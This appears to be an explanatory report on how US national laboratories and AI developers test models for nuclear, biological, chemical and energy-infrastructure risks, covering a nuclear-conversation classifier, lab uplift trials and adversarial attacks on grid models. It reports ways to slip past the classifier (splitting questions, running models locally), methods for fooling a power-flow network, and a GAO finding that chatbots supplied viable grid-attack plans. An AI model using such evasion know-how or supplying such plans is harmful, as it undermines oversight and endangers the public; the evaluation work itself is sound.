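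The classifier raised no false alarms on the 81 benign prompts, which at the usual 95% confidence level rules out a false-alarm rate above roughly 3.6%, but not one of 1% or 2%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in 81 prompts is (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which is 5% when *p* is about 3.6%. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but about 80 made-up examples are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

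Whether the true rate is zero or 3% matters because very few people who talk to a chatbot about nuclear subjects are trying to build a bomb. Nobody has published how few. Assume, purely for illustration, that it is 1 conversation in 1,000, and that the classifier reads 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects. Then 100 are harmful and 99,900 are innocent. At the reported detection rate it flags about 95 of the harmful ones and misses 5. The number of innocent people it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

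| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the test result) | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 3.6% (the upper bound) | 95 | 3,596 | 97% |

A classifier that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 innocent conversations would still flag more innocent conversations than harmful ones. If fewer than one in 1,000 conversations are harmful, an even larger share of the flagged conversations would be innocent.

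If 1 in 10,000 prompts were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that about 91% of flagged prompts were benign. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the partners would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

Anthropic wrote the prompts to be clearly harmful or clearly benign, so they weren't the fair sample of real conversations that the analysis above assumes. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final figures come from prompts that had already guided adjustments to the classifier, they will overstate how well it performs on new ones. Anthropic has not said whether it kept a separate set of prompts for the final test.

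### What happened in deployment

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier soon wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, caught these mistakes. It reviews several flagged conversations together, which supplies context that the classifier lacks. A second stage like this can make a classifier usable even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose that, in the worst row of the table, the review cleared 95% of the innocent conversations and none of the harmful ones. About 180 innocent conversations would remain alongside the 95 harmful ones, few enough for people to read. But Anthropic did not publish how often the classifier raised false alarms on real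 traffic, or how many of them the second stage cleared.

There is less evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations in real use. In the one example Anthropic gave, it flagged the company's own red-teamers, who were deliberately sending concerning prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than a test on prompts written to evaluate the classifier, because nobody was trying to make it look good. But a company red-teamer may be more blatant than a real proliferator, who has good reason to split a project into ordinary-looking questions.

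The number of harmful conversations the classifier catches also depends on how much traffic it checks. If it checks only a tenth of the traffic, a 94.8% detection rate means it catches about 9.5% of all harmful conversations. Anthropic did not say what percentage of traffic the classifier checks.

### What the classifier does not reveal about Claude

The project is good evidence that a government agency can use secret expertise to improve a company's safeguard without revealing it. It provides almost no evidence of how much Claude could help a weapons program. Anthropic may have built the classifier because NNSA found something alarming or as a precaution against later models, and the detection rate doesn't show which.

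The models that Axios named in 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. Even if NNSA published everything it learned about them, the results would be a poor guide to a model released in late 2026.

By contrast, OpenAI published the results of its earlier testing, but its testers had no access to nuclear secrets. The system card for o1, OpenAI's report on how it tested the 2024 model, describes 42 conversations between nine experts in nuclear and radiological subjects and a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. The experts were testing whether it could help someone make a weapon. They rated 32 conversations as low risk and 10 as medium. Four were first rated high, but other experts reviewed them and lowered the rating. The version with safeguards refused all the prompts rated medium or high.

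OpenAI concluded that, as far as it could test, this safeguarded version could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. The company had used no classified information, so it could not assess some steps of weapons development. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with DOE.

### What other developers have done since

OpenAI has since given nuclear risk less weight than biological risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities as a "tracked" category, which the company measures for each major release. It lists nuclear and radiological capabilities as a "research" category, for risks that don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, which include being plausible and measurable. If a model turned out to have such capabilities, OpenAI would consult the government about stronger safeguards.

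OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains why the company puts biological tests first. Making a working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, special equipment and fissile material, so OpenAI holds that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. This is a reasonable use of a company's limited time, but it also means that if NNSA doesn't test whether a model can help design nuclear weapons, probably nobody else will do so thoroughly.

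Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes its chemical and biological tests at length but has no nuclear or radiological section. Readers can't tell from it whether NNSA tested the models and kept the results secret or didn't test them at all.

The most detailed public data come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The researchers recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and asked them to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some had an unreleased frontier model from the start. Others had only an internet search engine, and some of them returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model.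 Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

The researchers decided beforehand what would count as material uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans written from scratch. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so making one doesn't require designing a warhead.

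In the nuclear task, participants played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and get it across a border. The model gave no material uplift, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the task didn't involve building a bomb. Nobody carried out the plans either, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

Unlike NNSA's public work, the study gives a full account of what happened after a bad result. The developers trained the model further on adversarial examples and updated the filter on its conversations. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

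There is no public evidence that another developer has adopted the classifier. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Five months later, the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) listed classifiers among several possible safeguards but did not report that any other company was using this one.

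After workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025, the forum concentrated on whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. It set weapons design aside because progress there would require highly classified information. The experts argued that a would-be bomb maker is held back mainly by a lack of material, and much less by a lack of knowledge. If so, testing the locks and computer networks at nuclear sites may be a better use of money than testing chatbots.

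This argument is strong for terrorists, who would have to steal their material, but weaker for a government that has or can produce material and needs help with the design. The forum's workshops dealt with the security of civilian materials and facilities, so they didn't settle how much AI might help such a government. The weapons laboratories would have to answer that question. A government might also prefer to run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no classifier would monitor its use.

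Some tests with "nuclear" in the name measure how models advise governments or help run nuclear power stations, rather than whether they could help someone build a bomb. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what models advise states to do in 151 invented scenarios, half of them about escalation. How often a model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons depended on which state it was advising. This matters to a defense ministry that wants an AI adviser, but a model that gives wise advice on arms control could still help someone build a bomb.

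### NNSA's testing since 2025

The Department of Energy's *AI* page says that DOE, through NNSA, leads the government's safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. It doesn't give the number of tests or name the models.

The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, awarded NNSA $28.4 million for a project that started in December 2025. According to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, limited infrastructure was preventing NNSA from evaluating models rapidly for nuclear security threats. Under Biden's memorandum, NNSA should have been able, by the spring of 2025, to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days. The project's justification suggests that NNSA still couldn't do this reliably at the end of that year.

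Besides AI testing, the money has to pay for software that maps wildfires near nuclear sites and a tool that assesses radiological accidents, and the fund doesn't give a breakdown. As of the fund's latest count, NNSA had committed about $7.8 million of the total.

On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, NNSA's best-known partner (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. Trump gave agencies six months to phase out the technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026) that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the technology.

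The spokesperson's statement did not mention the red teaming or the classifier. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own traffic, so the company could keep using it without the government. Red teaming is more vulnerable because NNSA's experts need a copy of the model on a government system, which an order to stop using Claude could be read to cover. A dispute about military contracts could therefore have ended the government's access to a model it wanted to test for nuclear risk. The *ATOMIC Act*, a House bill, would have the largest developers give DOE secure access for nuclear evaluations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026).

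## How do the laboratories measure AI's help with biological and chemical work?

Los Alamos has published the results of a small trial of whether an AI model helps beginners do laboratory biology. Ten employees took part, five with an OpenAI model and five without it. The trial found no clear difference between the two groups, but a trial of that size can detect only a huge effect. The researchers did learn a good deal about how to run such trials. Much larger studies outside the national laboratories give a better idea of how much AI helps. For chemistry, and for biology at the other laboratories, the public documents mostly announce work without reporting results.

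### What Los Alamos and OpenAI planned

On July 10, 2024, the two organizations announced that they would test how well GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, could help people at the laboratory bench. GPT-4o is multimodal, meaning it handles images and speech as well as text, so a user who doesn't recognize a piece of equipment can point a camera at it and ask. OpenAI's earlier tests were entirely written. In one of them, 100 people answered questions about creating biological threats, and GPT-4 improved their accuracy only slightly, which could have been due to chance, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. OpenAI (2024) argued that written tests are incomplete because describing a laboratory measurement is much easier than carrying it out properly on a real sample.

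The partners chose ordinary, safe procedures as stand-ins for more worrying ones. The candidate tasks were to introduce foreign genetic material into an organism, keep cells alive, and separate cells. In its announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts as participants, while OpenAI mentioned both experts and novices in its own. Both connected the work to Biden's 2023 executive order.

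Los Alamos had also set up the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG) to study the benefits and risks of AI. OpenAI's announcement calls it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group and quotes Nick Generous, a deputy group leader at the laboratory, as saying the group would lead the work. Generous co-wrote the paper that came out 17 months later, but the paper doesn't mention AIRTAG, so it is hard to tell what the group itself has done.

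Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that researchers at Los Alamos had been assessing GPT-4o since July 2024. The study that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025 is narrower than the plan. It had no expert participants, covered one procedure, and in its final form used only text.

The researchers dropped video and speech because some volunteers found that the assistant interrupted too often, disliked its voice, or had trouble placing the camera, and most relied on written instructions instead. That version also kept mentioning a red button that didn't exist. The researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and encouraged volunteers to use its "deep research" mode. The invented buttons seemed to go away, but volunteers complained that o1's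 answers were so long that reading them slowed the work down.

### How the trial worked

The ten participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI. Each participant had to put a supplied gene construct into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to make proinsulin, and prepare a sample in which mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, could confirm the product. The laboratory provided the materials and equipment, and a technician had checked that the task could be done with them. Participants had to work out the method themselves.

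The task took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before. Participants worked separately while observers watched for safety. Anyone who failed could try a second time. If participants got stuck, an expert assisted them, for example by helping to word another prompt without giving away the next step.

The table below shows the results. The last column is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect.

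| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Finished all three days, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |

On the first attempt, one internet user failed on day 1. On day 2, three of the four remaining internet users failed, and so did two of the five AI users. Everyone who reached day 3 passed it. After the second attempt, the AI group was ahead by one person. One person in each group finished every step only for the mass spectrometer to find no proinsulin. (The paper's text credits the internet group with one extra success on the second attempt. Its table shows two, which agrees with the total of three that the text also gives.)

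The experts' help makes the comparison harder to interpret. An amateur working alone on something dangerous would have no expert to ask. Help for the internet group could have hidden an advantage from AI, while help with wording prompts could have exaggerated it. Because of this help, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the internet group's success rate as a reliable baseline.

### What ten participants can show

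The p-values in the table come from Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups. On the first attempt, four of the ten participants finished. If AI made no difference, each of the 210 possible sets of four participants was equally likely to be the four who finished. In 110 of those sets, the successes divide between the groups at least as unevenly as the observed three to one. The p-value is therefore 110/210, or about 0.52, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

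Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With five people in each group, the result must be at least as lopsided as five successes against one. There are again 210 ways to choose the six people who succeeded from the ten. Only 5 of these include every AI user, and another 5 include every internet user, so the two-sided p-value is 10/210, or about 0.048. Four successes against none gives the same p-value, while five against two gives 0.17.

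Taken at face value, the first attempts suggest that AI tripled a beginner's chance of finishing, from 20% to 60%. Even if the true effect were that large, a trial with groups of five would produce a statistically significant result only about 14% of the time. The researchers would have needed nearly 30 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift and say that the trial was too small for statistical significance. The results are equally consistent with no uplift. Five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory published a less careful publicity piece, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which said that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills, for good purposes and possibly for malicious ones. It gave no group sizes or success rates.

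The model was also getting old. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had replaced o1 with newer models, including GPT-5 in August 2025.

### What the researchers learned about designing trials

The researchers describe their study as a pilot, and much of the paper is advice for future studies. They distinguish "real uplift", an improvement in what someone can do in the laboratory, from an improvement in what that person knows or can describe. To measure real uplift, they want a task with five properties, which they rank by importance.

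1. **Safe.** Neither the task nor any likely mistake should create a hazard. Harmless materials that become dangerous when combined are ruled out, even if the instructions never call for combining them.
2. **Resolving.** Few or no people should be able to finish without AI. If most of them can, there is little room for AI to improve on their results.
3. **Representative.** The task and equipment should resemble what a particular kind of attacker would use. A lone amateur wouldn't have an expensive instrument, so a trial about lone amateurs shouldn't supply one.
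4. **Segmented.** People who fail one part should still be able to attempt the next, so that researchers can see where AI helps.
5. **Objective.** Researchers should measure results with instruments where they can, and record what people do without guessing at what they are thinking.

By these standards their own task was too easy, since three of the five people without AI eventually finished it. They doubt that anyone can cheaply find a task that is both resolving and representative. They suggest starting from a realistic task and making it harder, for example by setting a time limit or leaving out some supplies.

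Their most debatable advice is to abandon formal hypothesis testing. They argue that people vary so much in aptitude and motivation that a trial should instead describe in detail what went wrong and how AI changed people's behavior. Their rule of thumb for the size of the AI group is one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a very determined attacker, who gives up 1% of the time, that means about 100 people. This is meant to catch successes that happen only about 1% of the time, but if each person has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 will contain at least one success only 63% of the time. It takes about 300 people to raise that to 95%.

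Their approach makes sense for finding out how AI helps. The red button showed that beginners have trouble with equipment, and it led Romero-Severson and colleagues to suggest that models might refuse to give detailed operating instructions for common laboratory equipment. That would also inconvenience many students. The approach works less well for a developer or government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because that decision needs a reliable comparison between groups as well as a good description of how AI helps. In the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, the developers retrained a model after it exceeded thresholds that the researchers had set in advance, so Romero-Severson and colleagues' statement that nobody currently uses uplift studies for such yes-or-no decisions is no longer entirely true.

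The researchers also concede that trials like theirs take weeks to months and can't be repeated for every new model. They propose that a consortium run one or more large trials, identify the points where AI makes a difference, and turn those points into a benchmark that anyone can run quickly on later models. Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own discretionary research program, and OpenAI provided technical advice and access to its models.

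### A larger trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in Massachusetts that comes close to what Los Alamos recommended. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance and randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The classifiers that normally block answers about dangerous biology were turned off, so the trial measured what the models could do without those safeguards.

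The percentage of each group that succeeded varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus that can't replicate (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

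The difference in the last row is between four people and five. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have reversed it.

AI seems to have helped most with cell culture. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner, and among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues made many comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. The stronger evidence is that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These steps aren't independent, since someone who fails early can't reach the later ones, but the pattern would still be unlikely if AI were no help.

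This trial's tasks were too hard, the opposite of the problem at Los Alamos. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI had raised the success rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial with 153 people would probably have missed it.

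This complicates the advice to choose a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI. Such a task can reveal a large effect, since a 40% success rate in the AI group would have been obvious, but it is bad at revealing a moderate one because hardly anyone in either group finishes. Both research teams recommend breaking the task into steps, which recovers some of the lost information. But a measurable gain on an early step doesn't necessarily mean that more people will finish the whole task.

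The low success rates surprised the experts too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The typical respondent predicted that 12% of the study's participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. People with a record of accurate forecasting did better, at 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to help much more than it did. After seeing the results, the typical respondent lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

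Even someone who completed all the core tasks would have been a long way from making a weapon. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, did simplified versions of some of the work, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. She says evaluators can't safely test the whole path, so they have to rely on snapshots of parts of it.

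### Why written tests show larger gains

Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used several of the same models as Hong and colleagues, but tested novices entirely on computers. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. People with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores.

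Novices in the study were right about 17% of the time with AI and about 5% without it, so AI made them about three and a half times as accurate. The study's best-known figure, that AI made novices "4.16 times" more accurate, is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% is odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported 17%. The improvement is still far bigger than the one Hong and colleagues saw in hands-on laboratory work.

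Part of the explanation is that the model can do the whole job in a written test. On a molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% by itself, compared with 25% for novices using AI. Many novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, the model can't look after the cells, so the result depends on what the person does with its advice.

AI also helps most when the difficulty lies in finding information. The one benchmark on which it gave Zhang and colleagues' novices no advantage was a virology design task, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone doing that task received the scientific paper that it was based on, so there was much less to look up. (This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out and the models sometimes refused to help.)

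Beginners are also poor judges of advice. Experts write benchmark questions in the right technical terms and include the relevant facts, but a beginner may not know which facts are relevant, or may follow a wrong answer for days. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. As the weeks passed, the AI group came to think AI was helping less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

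Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. It is easier to learn what healthy cells look like, or how to avoid contaminating them, by watching someone than by reading a description. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The last explanation is that the models were wrong. Assembling DNA was the only task on which the AI group did worse, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Rodriguez and colleagues blamed many of the failures on the choice of DNA pieces, which takes no manual skill and which a written test could have covered.

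### What newer models may have changed

If the main obstacle is wrong advice, better models will remove it, but they will help much less if the obstacle is manual skill.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues favors wrong advice as the explanation, at least for assembling DNA. Models from 2026 avoid several of the old mistakes and cope better with badly worded prompts. A rough calculation shows how much these improvements could matter. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had made a workable choice, and 41% had then succeeded, as happened among those who did choose well, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA correctly, compared with 12 in the trial. But people who chose well were probably more capable than the rest, so 25 is best read as an upper estimate, and it applies to only one of the three core tasks.

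*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an analysis by researchers who argue that people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, and who report that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live, dangerous virus. The review itself still concludes that hands-on work is a substantial barrier. It also cautions against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from hands-on laboratory tests, because the tasks differ so much.

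Robots could also weaken the barrier. The review describes experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. If a machine can do the delicate work, a trial of beginners' manual skill will miss part of the risk. Few lone amateurs own such a machine, so this matters more for organized groups and people who already work in well-equipped laboratories.

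Newer models are also becoming more useful to experienced people. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, had GPT-5 improve a laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. The model analyzed each set of results and proposed what to try next. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, including messy images and failed experiments. These tasks are closer than textbook questions to what beginners need help with, but they don't test whether a beginner would think to photograph the right thing.

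Only another trial can show how much current models help novices with laboratory work. After seeing the first results, the typical forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of a group using AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. Those forecasts came before the reanalysis, so they may be too low.

Developers release models too quickly for trials like this to keep up. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, noted that four new frontier models came out during it. He proposed running a new trial about every six months, with quick benchmarks for each release in between. That schedule is reasonable if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but it doesn't work for a model whose weights are already public.

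The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a major biology benchmark, and occupied four people for more than a year. METR regards skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Still, two such trials a year would use more than a third of the $10 million budget that the Associated Press reported for NIST's testing center. The national laboratories are much better equipped to run these trials because they already have wet laboratories, biologists and ethics boards. The consortium that Los Alamos suggested would be a natural way to run them.

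In the meantime, some developers rely on small planning exercises. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's model or a competitor's, Kimi K3, to plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus. One participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, so the comparison between the two models would have looked very different without that person. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and says its own wet-laboratory trials are at an early stage.

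### Chemistry and the other laboratories

The laboratories' public record on chemical risks consists of assignments and intentions. The 2024 agreement with NIST and the TRAINS announcement both cover chemistry, but neither reports a test. In its 2025 summary of the biology trial, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that OpenAI's work with the national laboratories could transform how AI systems guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the trial involved no chemical weapons work. The DualChem benchmark has published results, but it came from Scale AI and NIST's testing center.

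There is similarly little detail about biology work at Lawrence Livermore, Pacific Northwest and the other laboratories in TRAINS. The taskforce's announcement lists them as members but reports no test results. Some of this work may be classified, or finished but unpublished, so the lack of detail is not evidence that they have done nothing.

A chemical version of the Los Alamos trial would be harder to run safely. The biology trial could use a harmless bacterium, and a participant who made a mistake usually ended up with an empty dish. In chemistry, a beginner who combines the wrong ordinary materials can cause a fire or release a toxic gas, which the first of the Los Alamos criteria is meant to exclude. Researchers would have to find a harmless reaction that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, and limit the available materials so that no likely mistake could hurt anyone. Active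 Site has named chemical synthesis among the skills its method could be extended to.

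## How do the laboratories test AI for energy systems and other critical infrastructure?

Tests for nuclear, biological and chemical risk mostly concern people who would use a model to do harm. When a utility builds a model into a power grid, the model itself can be the weak point. An attacker might feed it false readings or get it to reveal private data, or the model might make a mistake while people are relying on it. Several national laboratories have built tools to test for these problems, but most of what they have published describes the tools without giving results. The most detailed public data from a laboratory come from a small experiment at Los Alamos.

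### How this differs from misuse

In 2024 DOE sorted the risks of AI in energy infrastructure into four kinds, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DOE rolls out initial assessment report on AI benefits and risks*. AI can fail by accident, attackers can target it, attackers can use it to carry out attacks, and someone can tamper with the software that goes into it.

Using AI as a weapon against infrastructure is a form of misuse, and NSA's classified cyber benchmark covers part of it. According to MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, reported in November 2026 that consumer chatbots had supplied plans for attacking the power grid that it judged, with expert help, to be largely viable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports Anthropic's objection that GAO had not measured what someone could do without AI.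 Without that comparison, the finding doesn't measure uplift.

The other risks need a different kind of test. A refusal is often the best result when a stranger asks about nerve agents, but in a control room it could leave an operator without an answer in an emergency. Unlike chatbots, many grid models can't refuse anyway, because they take in numbers, such as voltages, and produce other numbers.

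NIST (2025) lists evasion, poisoning and privacy breaches among the attacks on AI systems. In an evasion attack, someone alters a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Poisoning corrupts the model's training data. A privacy attack extracts information from the model, for example about the customers whose meter readings it was trained on.

### A published attack on a grid model

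Grid operators need to know the voltage at each point in the grid for a given pattern of supply and demand. They can calculate this by solving the AC power flow equations, but they have to do so often, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions quickly. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power flow*, Parker (2026) used a supercomputer at Los Alamos to search for inputs that would cause large errors in one of these networks.

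The network learned from 48,600 solved examples on a standard test grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). Its errors on those examples were about as small as other researchers had reported. Parker then ran two kinds of search.

One looked for the largest possible error. It found voltage predictions that were off by as much as 8% of the grid's normal voltage.

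The other looked for the smallest change to an ordinary input that would hide a problem. On this grid, the voltage at a bus shouldn't fall below 94% of normal. Parker searched for cases in which the network predicted a voltage of at least 94% when the true one was 90% or lower. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only one or two inputs. In the easiest case, a change of 4% of normal voltage at a single bus was enough. An operator who relied on these predictions would have missed the low voltage.

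The 26 failed attempts don't prove that those cases are safe, because the search can miss attacks. Parker also kept customers' demand fixed and expects that varying it would reveal worse errors. But the search used the network's internal workings, which a real attacker might not have access to, and a 14-bus system is much smaller than a real grid. Parker suggests training the network on more low-voltage examples, since many of the attacks pushed voltages close to the lower limit.

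This was a test of a research model, and there is no sign that a utility was using it. The test shows that a model can do well on thousands of ordinary examples and still have serious errors that someone looking for them can easily find.

### Livermore's testbeds

Lawrence Livermore's Mjölnir AI Testbed is meant to let utilities run this kind of search on their own models. The laboratory launched it in April 2026 with DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), as part of the Genesis Mission. Electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, laboratories and other research institutions can use it.

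According to CESER (2026), a user uploads a model that supports energy operations, planning or grid management and chooses from a variety of adversarial tests. Some attacks are designed to manipulate the model's behavior, and others to extract private information. The platform measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. Users can also see how an attack affects the energy application that depends on the model.

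Because the platform measures these weaknesses, a utility can compare two products and see which is more robust and by how much. That would be useful to a buyer who otherwise has only the vendors' claims. But the measured difference depends on which attacks the testbed uses. A vendor could train its model against those attacks and get a better score without making the model any safer against a new one. CESER has not published a list of the attacks, the scoring rules or results for any model.

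Language models and AI agents are harder to test because their performance depends on their instructions and tools as well as on the underlying model. In July 2026, Livermore and CESER introduced Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir for these systems. CESER (2026) points out that an ordinary benchmark changes only the model, so it can miss how a system will behave once a utility has set it up in its own way.

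Stormbreaker users can instead vary one part of the setup at a time. For example, they could give an agent the same task with and without access to a grid simulator to see how much the simulator affects the result. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The failure point is more informative than a pass mark if the utility knows how hard its own conditions get. The testbed covers both offensive and defensive uses of AI, so it doesn't only test AI as a component. CESER has published no results from it either.

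### Oak Ridge's attack tools

Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023, as Ballard reported in *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research* (2023). Besides energy, the center studies satellite imagery, biometrics, drones and AI systems that defend computer networks, according to the laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. To test the network defenses, it has a range that can simulate malware and large-scale cyber activity.

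The center has two main attack tools, Lantern and Photon. Lantern is for designing a single attack by hand. Researchers usually attack a model with thousands of altered inputs and report the percentage that fool it, called the attack success rate. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lantern* that real attackers seldom work in bulk. Someone who wants to get one photograph past a face recognition system will keep adjusting that photograph until it succeeds, and doesn't care how well the method works on average.

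With Lantern, a user uploads an image, picks a method of attack, marks the area that the attack may change, and sees the result immediately. In one example, the user alters only a minivan's bumper to make a model mistake the vehicle for a sports car. Edmon Begoli, the center's director, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that the tool would help researchers understand attacks on critical infrastructure. But the published examples are all pictures of vehicles and faces. A false voltage reading would have to be plausible to other equipment on the grid, which is a different problem from looking plausible to the human eye.

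Photon, which Oak Ridge publicized in March 2026, runs automated attacks on AI models at a very large scale. It starts with attacks from the scientific literature, refines the ones that work, and searches for new weaknesses until it can't make a model's performance any worse. Its attacking programs share their results, so one program's success changes which attacks the others run.

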